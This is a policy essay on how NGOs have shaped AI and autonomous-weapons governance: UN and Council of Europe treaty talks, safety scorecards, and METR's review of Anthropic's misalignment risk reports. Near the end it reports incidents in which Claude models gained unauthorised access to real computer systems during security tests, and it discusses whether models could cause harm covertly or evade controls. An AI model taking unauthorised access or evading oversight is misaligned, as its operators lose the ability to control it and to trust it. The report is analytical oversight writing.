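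Negotiators announced a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by consensus. States will decide only after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The treaty's supporters had asked for one year of talks and a binding text, while the United States had asked for five years and a non-binding text.

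The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and one campaigner told NPR that it was a "nothing burger".

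Earlier mandates partly support the Swiss view. In 2021 the members told the experts to consider "possible measures". In 2023, Human Rights Watch (2024) notes, they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and now they have asked for the instrument itself. But each change of wording has taken two or three years, and every version has required consensus. Russia and the United States can still block a binding text in 2028. Even if no chair could have got more from the negotiations, the campaign's disappointment therefore seems better founded than the Swiss satisfaction.

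### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

The dispute over where to negotiate predates the latest mandate. Human Rights Watch (2019) warned CCW members that if they would not negotiate, willing states "will move down another path". In 2022 its *Agenda for Action* explained how. The treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons all came from negotiations whose participants shared the aim of making new law, could vote, worked to a deadline and let NGOs take part. The CCW had no shared aim, majority voting or deadline. It had long admitted NGOs, but Russia and India were trying to limit their part in the talks. Human Rights Watch predicted that the CCW could produce a weak voluntary commitment at best.

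Four years later, no group of governments has left the UN talks to negotiate a treaty elsewhere. Austria has come closest to doing what Canada did for the landmine treaty in 1996. It hosted 144 states at a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024, but it didn't invite them back to sign a treaty by a fixed date, as Canada had.

The main argument for staying with the CCW is that it includes the countries building these weapons. A mine ban is useful even without them, but a promise by Austria or Panama not to use autonomous weapons does little for civilians in a war between countries that haven't promised the same. A weaker text that the United States and Russia accepted might affect more weapons than a strong one they ignored. Some policymakers also see even a voluntary agreement as a step towards a norm, according to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on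 autonomous weapons*, while others fear that a modest result now would make a stronger one less likely.

Those who want to leave the existing talks reply that the major powers have had since 2014 to agree to something and have used the time to develop the weapons. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munition and nuclear bans, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. States that don't join might still follow some of its rules, as several did when they stopped exporting landmines. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that, unlike nuclear weapons, some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even make, including for criminals and armed groups. If so, a treaty that required a hundred states to control exports and prosecute private makers would be useful even without the great powers. This is a stronger argument for proceeding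 without them than supporters of the nuclear ban had, although weapons that are easy to make are also hard to police.

Stop Killer Robots has avoided choosing a forum. In August 2026 it told governments that the forum was "less important than starting the process itself", and suggested a route that partly avoids the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if a majority (at least 65) agree, he must convene a negotiating conference open to every state.

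The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough to open a conference. But saying they are ready to negotiate is easier than outvoting the United States, and several of these governments gave way in November. Article 8 also provides for states to adopt new protocols "in the same manner" as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could argue that a majority can open a conference but cannot adopt a protocol there without consensus. A separate treaty, or one that the General Assembly launched, would avoid this problem.

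The new mandate makes each of these routes harder for now, because a hesitant government can say it wants to see what the experts produce in 2028.

### Where the landmine model fits badly

The landmine campaign could show governments tens of thousands of amputees, but in 2012 Stop Killer Robots had no victims to point to, because hardly anyone had used autonomous weapons. It argued from principle instead. Campaigners said that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes, and that there might be nobody to hold responsible for an unlawful killing that no person had decided on. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, called letting an algorithm make such decisions "a moral red line" and said better technology cannot fix the problem. These arguments may not persuade people who judge weapons by their results, since they would see a more accurate machine as an improvement.

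It is difficult to connect the victims of the wars of the 2020s with autonomous weapons. NPR cites a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but adds that people still control these drones remotely. Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran used AI to help find targets, which doesn't by itself make the weapons autonomous. Campaigners say that armies have, in a few cases, used drones that attack on their own. Even then, the wreckage may not show whether a person or the software chose the target, whereas a surgeon treating a mine injury knew what had caused it.

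Military value is a bigger obstacle. The landmine campaign found generals who thought armies could manage without mines, but few would say this of autonomous weapons today. The war in Ukraine has given both sides a strong reason to want autonomy, because a drone that can find its own target keeps going when the enemy jams its radio link, while a remotely piloted one becomes useless. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the Geneva conference.

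The campaign has responded by asking for less than a total ban. It began by demanding a prohibition on "fully autonomous weapons". It now wants to prohibit systems that people cannot meaningfully control and systems that target people, and to regulate the others. The Future of Life Institute (2024) suggests limits on where and for how long such weapons may operate. An army could then keep an automatic gun that shoots down missiles, and perhaps a drone that hunts tanks in a small area. According to the Guardian, Ukraine was among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one. But a ban on systems that target people would still deny armies weapons they may want, and the expert group's text does not include such a ban.

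A treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify because a weapon's autonomy can depend on its software. A state can destroy its stockpile of mines in front of witnesses, but a software update may make a human-controlled drone autonomous without any change that an inspector or a satellite could see. Opponents of a treaty also say that states must agree on a definition before they negotiate. The Future of Life Institute replies that governments opened the cluster munition talks without one and left it until the end. This is a fair answer about procedure, but it doesn't solve the verification problem.

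Campaigners can point out that the laser protocol has no inspections either, and that the landmine treaty allows them but has never used them. Those bans relied on people recognising the weapon or its injuries afterwards. For autonomous weapons, the nearest substitute would be the army's own record of what the software did and who authorised the attack. An investigator would need the army's permission to read it. The expert group's draft referred to traceability, which such records depend on, until the cuts in September.

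## AI treaties and the United Nations: NGOs inside and outside the room

NGOs heard most of the debate on autonomous weapons but could not break the deadlock. At the Council of Europe, governments drafted the first binding treaty on AI in a group closed to NGOs. The United Nations let accredited NGOs speak at its talks on a cybercrime treaty, and in July 2026 it invited them to a new forum on AI that was not negotiating a treaty.

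### Closed drafting in Strasbourg

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has 46 member states and oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. Non-member countries can join its treaties, so the United States, Canada and Japan took part in the AI talks as observers, without a vote.

NGOs had good access at first. From 2019 to 2021 they attended every meeting of a preparatory committee, made suggestions and worked with national delegations. The committee recommended a binding treaty, and a new committee took over in 2022 to negotiate it. In January 2023, governments moved the drafting into a group open only to governments.

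The request came from the United States, which did not want countries' positions to become public, according to a Euractiv report quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Euractiv's anonymous sources said the committee had never formally decided the matter. The secretariat wanted the United States to sign the treaty, and recorded the American proposal in the minutes as if everyone had agreed. Officials interviewed by Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, gave similar reasons in milder terms. They wanted to work fast and talk frankly, and somebody had been leaking positions.

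The 68 representatives of NGOs, universities and companies could still attend the full committee's meetings. But the drafting group's papers were confidential, so an NGO could not consult its members about them. When the committee sent out drafts for comment, it left little time to reply. NGOs often repeated their written comments aloud to make sure someone had noticed them.

In *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), three members of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American NGO with observer status, compared how the Council of Europe had handled two earlier treaties. Governments largely kept civil society out when they wrote the 2001 cybercrime convention, which was about police cooperation, but welcomed it when they updated the Council's privacy convention. A treaty on AI and human rights had more in common with the privacy convention.

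### What NGOs asked for and what they got

In July 2023, the observers set out their priorities in a joint statement, ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). Just before the last round of talks, about 90 organisations signed AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024). The table compares their demands with the treaty text published by the Council of Europe (2024).

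| NGO demand | Final treaty |
|---|---|
| Equal duties for companies and public bodies | Full duties for public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each state must "address risks and impacts" but chooses how |
| No blanket exemption for national security | States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, on the "understanding" that these respect international law |
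| No blanket exemption for defence | National defence is outside the treaty |
| Mandatory, public impact assessments | States must make sure that someone assesses the risks, but need not publish the results |
| Criteria for banning unacceptable systems | Each state considers for itself whether to ban a use |

If a city uses software to look for benefit fraud, the treaty applies in full, even if a contractor runs the software. If a bank uses similar software to refuse loans, the government only has to declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles to the bank or take "other appropriate measures".

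The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies by default. The United States would accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, because Congress had passed no general law on private uses. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the United States, and their side mostly won. The first draft, which Statewatch published, covered only AI systems run by the public sector, so the final clause is at least wider than that. Hoxtell credits the European Commission with the rule that states must declare what they will do about companies.

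American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that countries such as China could not join and then exempt their own abuses. The Commission had no mandate to agree, since EU governments had just insisted on exempting national security from the AI Act. The EU therefore supported the NGOs on covering companies and the United States supported them on covering national security, but the NGOs lost both arguments.

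A seat in the drafting group would probably not have enabled NGOs to change either result. Most negotiators cared more about attracting many countries than about strict rules, so any government that might not join had a strong case for a narrower treaty. NGOs lacked this leverage because they could not sign the treaty.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes the security clause as a blanket exemption, while Hoxtell counts the "understanding" attached to it as a victory for civil society. The victory is small, because human rights law already binds these governments, and a person wrongly flagged by an intelligence agency's software still cannot rely on the treaty's rules about notice and complaints. The understanding mainly stops a government from arguing that the treaty excused it from its other obligations.

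Drawing on interviews, Hoxtell also credits NGOs for the treaty's duty to assess effects on human rights. Officials said that NGO arguments had influenced their positions and the wording, especially in the treaty's explanatory report. They may be right, but they had just shut NGOs out and so also had a reason to overstate NGOs' influence. The committee was already working on a method for assessing risks in 2022, before it closed the drafting to NGOs, so the treaty would probably have included some duty of this kind without them.

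Companies had the same limited access, and it bothered them much less. Meta, Microsoft and IBM all sent people to the full committee, but corporate attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. By then companies could see that the treaty would not directly impose new duties on them. Formal access made little difference to them because the most influential governments already agreed with them.

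The treaty is not yet in force. It needs ratification by five signatories, including three members of the Council of Europe. As of late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU in May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

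Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" instead. So far, the strongest commitments to cover companies under the treaty come from places that already regulate them or were willing to.

Hoxtell thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify the AI treaty under President Trump. It stayed out of the landmine treaty after negotiators in Oslo refused its main demands in 1997, and it will probably stay out of this one even though the negotiators in Strasbourg gave way to it on companies. That concession may have helped to bring in Canada, Japan and Britain, but none of them has ratified either.

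### The right to speak: the UN cybercrime convention

Russia proposed a UN treaty on cybercrime in 2019, and a committee of all member states negotiated it from 2022 to 2024. NGOs with consultative status could attend. Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* explains that the chair and the UN crime office also drew up a list of other NGOs, universities and companies, and that member states approved the list. Those on it could give their views to the committee.

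Most of the NGOs disliked the UN cybercrime treaty. It requires countries to help one another collect electronic evidence of "serious" crimes, which Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)* defines as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that jails its critics for five years could therefore ask another country for a critic's emails. The second country may refuse if it thinks the purpose is political, but it does not have to.

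The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objected that most of the investigative powers are mandatory, while each state decides how to apply the safeguards. One of its directors called the convention "a blank check for surveillance abuses" in Scientific American's *New U.N. Cybercrime Treaty Could Threaten Human Rights*. Technology companies and security researchers also opposed it. Access Now told delegates in its *Oral Statement UN AHC on Cybercrime Reconvened Concluding Session* (2024) that it had never seen these groups so united against a text that governments were cheering.

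The text improved during the talks. Governments dropped early proposals to include vaguely defined offences such as extremism. They added a clause barring any interpretation of the convention that would permit the suppression of human rights, along with articles on safeguards and personal data. Access Now welcomed the support for these articles but criticised the convention as a whole.

On the last day, Iran tried to remove several of the protections and forced a series of votes, but all its proposals lost. According to Digital Watch, the rules required a two-thirds majority on substantive matters when consensus failed. Under a strict consensus rule, Iran could have demanded cuts in exchange for letting the treaty through. The voting rule and the governments that wanted safeguards did more to save the protections that day than the NGOs in the room, although years of NGO argument may have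 helped persuade some of those governments.

Despite their access, NGOs did not get governments to reject or reopen the treaty, which was what many of them wanted most. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024. More than 80 states and the EU had signed by late September 2026, including France, Germany and Britain as well as Russia, China and North Korea. The convention needs 40 parties to take effect, according to UNODC, the UN crime office. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* showed three ratifications in July 2026, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, none of which is known for protecting online critics.

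These two treaties do not show that access is worthless, because the negotiations differed in almost every other way. The UN talks included governments that wanted to weaken human rights protections, which made a good text harder to get. NGOs at the UN could follow the bargaining, warn sympathetic delegations and inform the press, while in Strasbourg they often learned of a change after governments had agreed on it. But in both places NGOs had more effect on secondary clauses than on the large questions, which depended on what governments would accept.

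NGOs admitted to the drafting of a treaty are not guaranteed a place in its supervision. The cybercrime committee met in January 2026 to write rules for the conference that will supervise the convention, but could not agree on them. GI-TOC, a Geneva organisation that studies organised crime, reports that the main dispute was over admitting observers from civil society, business and universities. If the opponents win, NGOs that spoke during the negotiation will have to monitor the treaty from outside the conference. The Council of Europe's AI treaty leaves the same question to its members, who will write their own conference's rules once the treaty takes effect.

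### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. ITU's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a circular from the UN telecommunications agency that helped organise the Dialogue, describes it as a platform for governments and "all relevant stakeholders" to discuss cooperation and share experience. The co-chairs write a summary afterwards, but participants do not negotiate a treaty.

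It was therefore easier for NGOs to attend than to speak. The Estonian co-chair counted 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. Three-minute statements from 100 governments would take up five hours of a two-day meeting.

Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a letter that 32 organisations sent to the co-chairs in April. They asked for at least half of the speaking time to go to people outside government, in sessions where NGOs and governments could answer each other directly. They also wanted a civil society liaison to work with the co-chairs, background papers seven working days in advance, and a published explanation of how the organisers used each contribution.

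Judging by the reactions afterwards, NGOs had little opportunity to take part. Five civil society coalitions wrote in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that chances for direct exchange with governments "remained limited", and that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented. At a meeting in Geneva on 8 July, several NGOs said they had never had a chance to engage. Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026) records a complaint that some consultations were "more monologue than dialogue". The Salvadoran co-chair acknowledged that Indigenous, environmental and women's groups were missing, and partly blamed language barriers.

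NGOs were better represented in the written submissions. Aneja and Gupta, two researchers at Digital Futures Lab, report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that civil society made more written submissions than any other group, and that over half of all suggestions came from Asia and Africa. It is unclear what the organisers did with them. In July, participants were still asking how the UN used their contributions, although the April letter had called for an explanation.

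For the next session, the five coalitions asked for help with visas, regional and online consultations, two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and a way to contribute for people who cannot take the floor. Their request on speaking time was more modest than the April letter's. They asked for civil society to be "adequately represented" among the plenary speakers, without naming a share. Visas may matter most, because the 2027 session is in New York.

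Aneja and Gupta object that researchers and NGOs had already documented most of the harms discussed at the UN Dialogue, and that the UN cannot turn the discussion into obligations. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was absent, and warfare and domestic surveillance hardly came up. Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to separate questions that need more discussion from harms with plenty of evidence, and to press governments and companies for enforceable rules on those harms.

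Critics are right that the Geneva forum lacks the power to impose rules, although a forum with that power would probably have been less open to NGOs. Governments risked little by admitting NGOs to a discussion in Geneva, but they shut NGOs out in Strasbourg when they began to write obligations.

### Red lines for advanced AI

The NGOs discussed so far in this section are mostly human rights organisations. Another group worries mainly about catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or people losing control of an AI system. These NGOs have relied more on public statements signed by famous people than on official access.

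In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, but they did not. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which was easy to do because it did not propose a rule.

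The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* was more definite. It asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. A red line is something that no AI system may do, or that nobody may use AI for. The call suggested examples, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons or letting a system copy itself without permission, but left the list to governments. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, organised it, and the journalist Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025.

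More than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates and former heads of state, along with over 70 organisations. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, also signed. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed in their own names, but their companies did not. A month later the Future of Life Institute went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported it.

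Governments have made little of this binding. Two days after the red lines call, the American representative told the UN Security Council that his government rejected centralised global governance of AI. With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have not reached an international agreement on red lines. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring and certain kinds of biometric surveillance, but EU legislators adopted it more than a year before the call.

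### Where rights groups and risk groups agree

Human rights groups and risk groups agree on several issues. The 2025 call's examples included mass surveillance and social scoring, which human rights groups have opposed for years. In their July 2026 report, the five coalitions asked the UN to support bans or moratoria on those practices and on AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Both lists also cover AI that uses lethal force. At the Geneva meeting on 8 July, one discussion group proposed a duty for developers to build systems that people can control, which is close to the risk groups' central demand.

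Some organisations work both inside and outside treaty negotiations. CAIDP, which opposed the closed drafting in Strasbourg, asked the US Federal Trade Commission in March 2023 to stop OpenAI from releasing new versions of GPT-4. Its founder, Marc Rotenberg, signed the pause letter.

NGOs disagree about what a rule should control. Rights groups usually object to a particular use of AI, such as police scanning faces in a crowd. They can point to people it has harmed and to human rights law that already applies. The five coalitions argued that the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI had already called for prohibitions. This is partly true. The resolution calls on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but it is not binding and does not name any such systems.

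Risk groups want limits on what a system is able to do, and sometimes on building it at all. They can find little support in existing law, and because the worst outcomes have not happened, they have to argue from tests and forecasts. The Council of Europe treaty exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing might interfere with human rights. Rights groups wanted the rules to cover a system's whole life, but Hoxtell found this a minor dispute compared with those over companies and security. For an organisation that fears losing control of a model during its development, the research exemption would be one of the treaty's largest gaps.

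Rights coalitions and risk groups also tend to want different people in the negotiations. Rights coalitions ask for more countries, more affected communities and more money for the UN human rights office. A limit on the most powerful models would need the agreement of only a few governments and companies, at least at first, and some risk groups would accept a deal among those few if it came sooner. Rights groups worry that such a deal would leave the same companies in charge.

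This distrust goes back at least to the 2023 pause letter. Within days, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied that the letter dwelt on imagined future harms and ignored the exploitation of workers and concentration of power already happening. Company executives' signatures on the extinction statement added to the distrust. But a government can act on both sets of concerns. For example, a duty to report serious incidents would cover both a wrongful arrest and a model that evaded its controls.

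### Guterres's deadline and the Paris Call

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Campaigners had asked for agreed red lines by the end of 2026, so even if governments meet Guterres's deadline, they will miss the campaigners' by almost a year. His term ends on 31 December, which leaves his successor to pursue the idea. The Global Dialogue meets again in 2027, but governments would have to give it or another body a mandate to negotiate.

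Smaller groups of countries have reached agreements faster by committing to less. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The call is voluntary and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

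The Next Web put one safety group's objection in its headline, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The objection is hard to dispute, because a company could decide that outside testing was not appropriate for a new model and still say it had kept its promise. Without a common limit, nobody could show that the model was too dangerous under the call's terms. The promise to share alerts is firmer, but unless somebody publishes the alerts, an NGO cannot know whether a company sent one.

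## NGOs that check what AI companies do

Nobody can enforce the Paris Call's promise of outside testing, because no international body has inspectors who can enter an AI company. A few governments run institutes that test new models, usually by agreement with the developer. Non-profits do much of the other checking. Many are national organisations, most of them American, but they examine companies whose products people use worldwide.

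Some of these non-profits grade companies using mostly public documents. They can criticise any company they like but may never see the most important facts. Others sign an agreement with a company and examine evidence that it does not publish. They learn far more, but their access lasts only as long as the company agrees to it.

### Scoring companies from public documents

The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which appears twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine American, Chinese and European companies and uses 37 indicators of responsible conduct, grouped into six domains. The institute collects policies, research papers and news reports on each company and sends each company a questionnaire. Seven unpaid outside experts then grade the companies and briefly explain their grades. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at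 Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

The grades convert to numbers on the scale that American universities use, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, did best:

| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic's grade | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2.7 |
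| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 3.3 |

The six values average 2.55, but Anthropic's published score is 2.66. The difference comes from rounding. OpenAI got a C for an overall score of 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3, so the index evidently rounds grades down. A domain marked B- could therefore have scored anything from 2.7 to just under 3.0. Allowing for this, the published totals fit an average that weights every domain equally.

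The domains are weighted equally, so a company's preparations for AI that people might lose control of (existential safety) count no more than how much it publishes. Without the governance and information-sharing domains, the average of Anthropic's letter grades would fall from 2.55 to 2.25. Companies that publish a lot therefore do well. The institute partly intends this, because it wants to make safety practices visible and comparable.

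Google DeepMind scored 2.01 (C) and Meta 1.32 (D+). Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Letter grades can make small differences look large. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, missing a C+ by only 0.02. No company got higher than a D+ for existential safety. The institute campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, and several of its graders have also called for much stricter limits, so a company trying to build superintelligence was unlikely to get a good mark in that category.

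eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs. Scorecards can also disagree. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only how companies manage risk. In July 2025 it gave Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the Future of Life Institute's index that month placed Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Both used public evidence, so the difference came mostly from what each organisation chose to measure.

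### Tracking voluntary promises

Other outsiders check whether companies keep their own promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all sixteen in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They wrote a rubric for each commitment and gave credit only for what a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

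The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero. The study measured whether the public could tell that a company was keeping its word, so a company that scored zero may still have good security that it prefers not to describe. Landmine Monitor can compare a government's report with what deminers and doctors have seen, but a reader of company documents often has nothing to compare them with.

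At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company was to state which risks it would find intolerable and what it would do as its models approached them. The Midas Project, a small American watchdog, set up a website to track who had complied. Elon Musk's company xAI had published only a draft and promised a final version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May 2025 that the deadline had passed, and xAI published the final version that August.

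Outsiders can easily see whether a company has a framework, but they have trouble telling whether the company follows it. The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Normally, only the company's staff would know that a model had come close to a threshold.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models and reviews companies' claims about the models' risks. Its first review of Anthropic was a pilot, published as *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic shared unpublished evidence with METR, and each organization revised its document during the review.

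In October 2026 METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, which means an AI system acting on aims its developers did not intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

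Anthropic concluded in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of 15 July 2026. It argued that the models probably cannot do much harm covertly, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if it had.

METR's best guess was that this conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good aims. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. There had also been an incident of a kind that the report had considered unlikely.

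This is less reassuring than the word "low" suggests. A model that is not capable of causing a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, but this argument weakens as models become more capable. METR did not think the rest of Anthropic's evidence was strong enough to replace it.

An earlier review reached a similar verdict. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, but METR found that its sample was too small, its questions were too coarse, and one missing answer had been counted as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

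### Access by consent

Evaluators of unreleased AI models need permission from the company they examine, whereas spyware investigators need it only from the phone's owner. The AI company also decides how much to show the evaluators and what they may publish. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, METR (2026) relied heavily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten working days to run its own tests. Anthropic could then edit METR's summary, although METR had to approve the final text.

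The terms have since improved. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It explained that it cannot publish all its safety evidence, because some would help malicious people or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. A Japanese news article, 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, sets out three levels of access:

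| Level | What the evaluator sees | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whatever Anthropic provides for a narrow study | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More than at level 1 | No approval needed, but Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | As at level 2 |

Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers and desks. They cannot normally see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models, and METR keeps them apart from its other staff to keep secrets from spreading. Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish, but it has the final say on which information it may remove. METR can tell readers when something has been removed and whether it mattered.

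METR soon had to use that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It had less access for the October review, when it saw only one document, but it published everything it wrote.

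Anthropic's reason is plausible, since methods for speeding up AI research would help its competitors and might make the field more dangerous. But a company could give the same reason to hide something embarrassing, and readers can rely only on METR's statement that Anthropic did not.

The access still produced information that outsiders would not otherwise have had. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk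 Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR accepts no payment from AI companies but uses their models for free, and it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, which makes its comparison of METR to the government examiners who work inside large banks misleading, because a bank cannot remove its examiners.

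The point about consent is the hardest to answer. METR has published criticisms, which is some evidence that friendship with the companies does not keep it quiet, but so far it has agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion each time. Nobody knows what would happen if METR judged the risk to be high and the company wanted to release a valuable model. Companies can also protect themselves earlier in the process. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each withdraw partway through the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, though all four took part.

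Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety, because companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of an AI system. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own view and identify evaluators who are too lenient. The November redactions show how far a company can limit what is published, even when the evaluator wants to publish it.

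### Effects on company conduct

The clearest effect of METR's access came while Anthropic was preparing for it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In August, staff collecting transcripts to share with METR came across some that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic might have found the fourth incident anyway, but preparing to share transcripts with METR brought it to light sooner.

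Public criticism has also changed some policies. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their shares unless they signed agreements never to criticise the company. Within days OpenAI said it would not enforce the agreements and released former staff from them. A year later it gave up a plan to end its non-profit parent's control of the business. NGOs and former employees had campaigned against the plan, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the legal power to obstruct it, and OpenAI cited its talks with them as one reason for the change.

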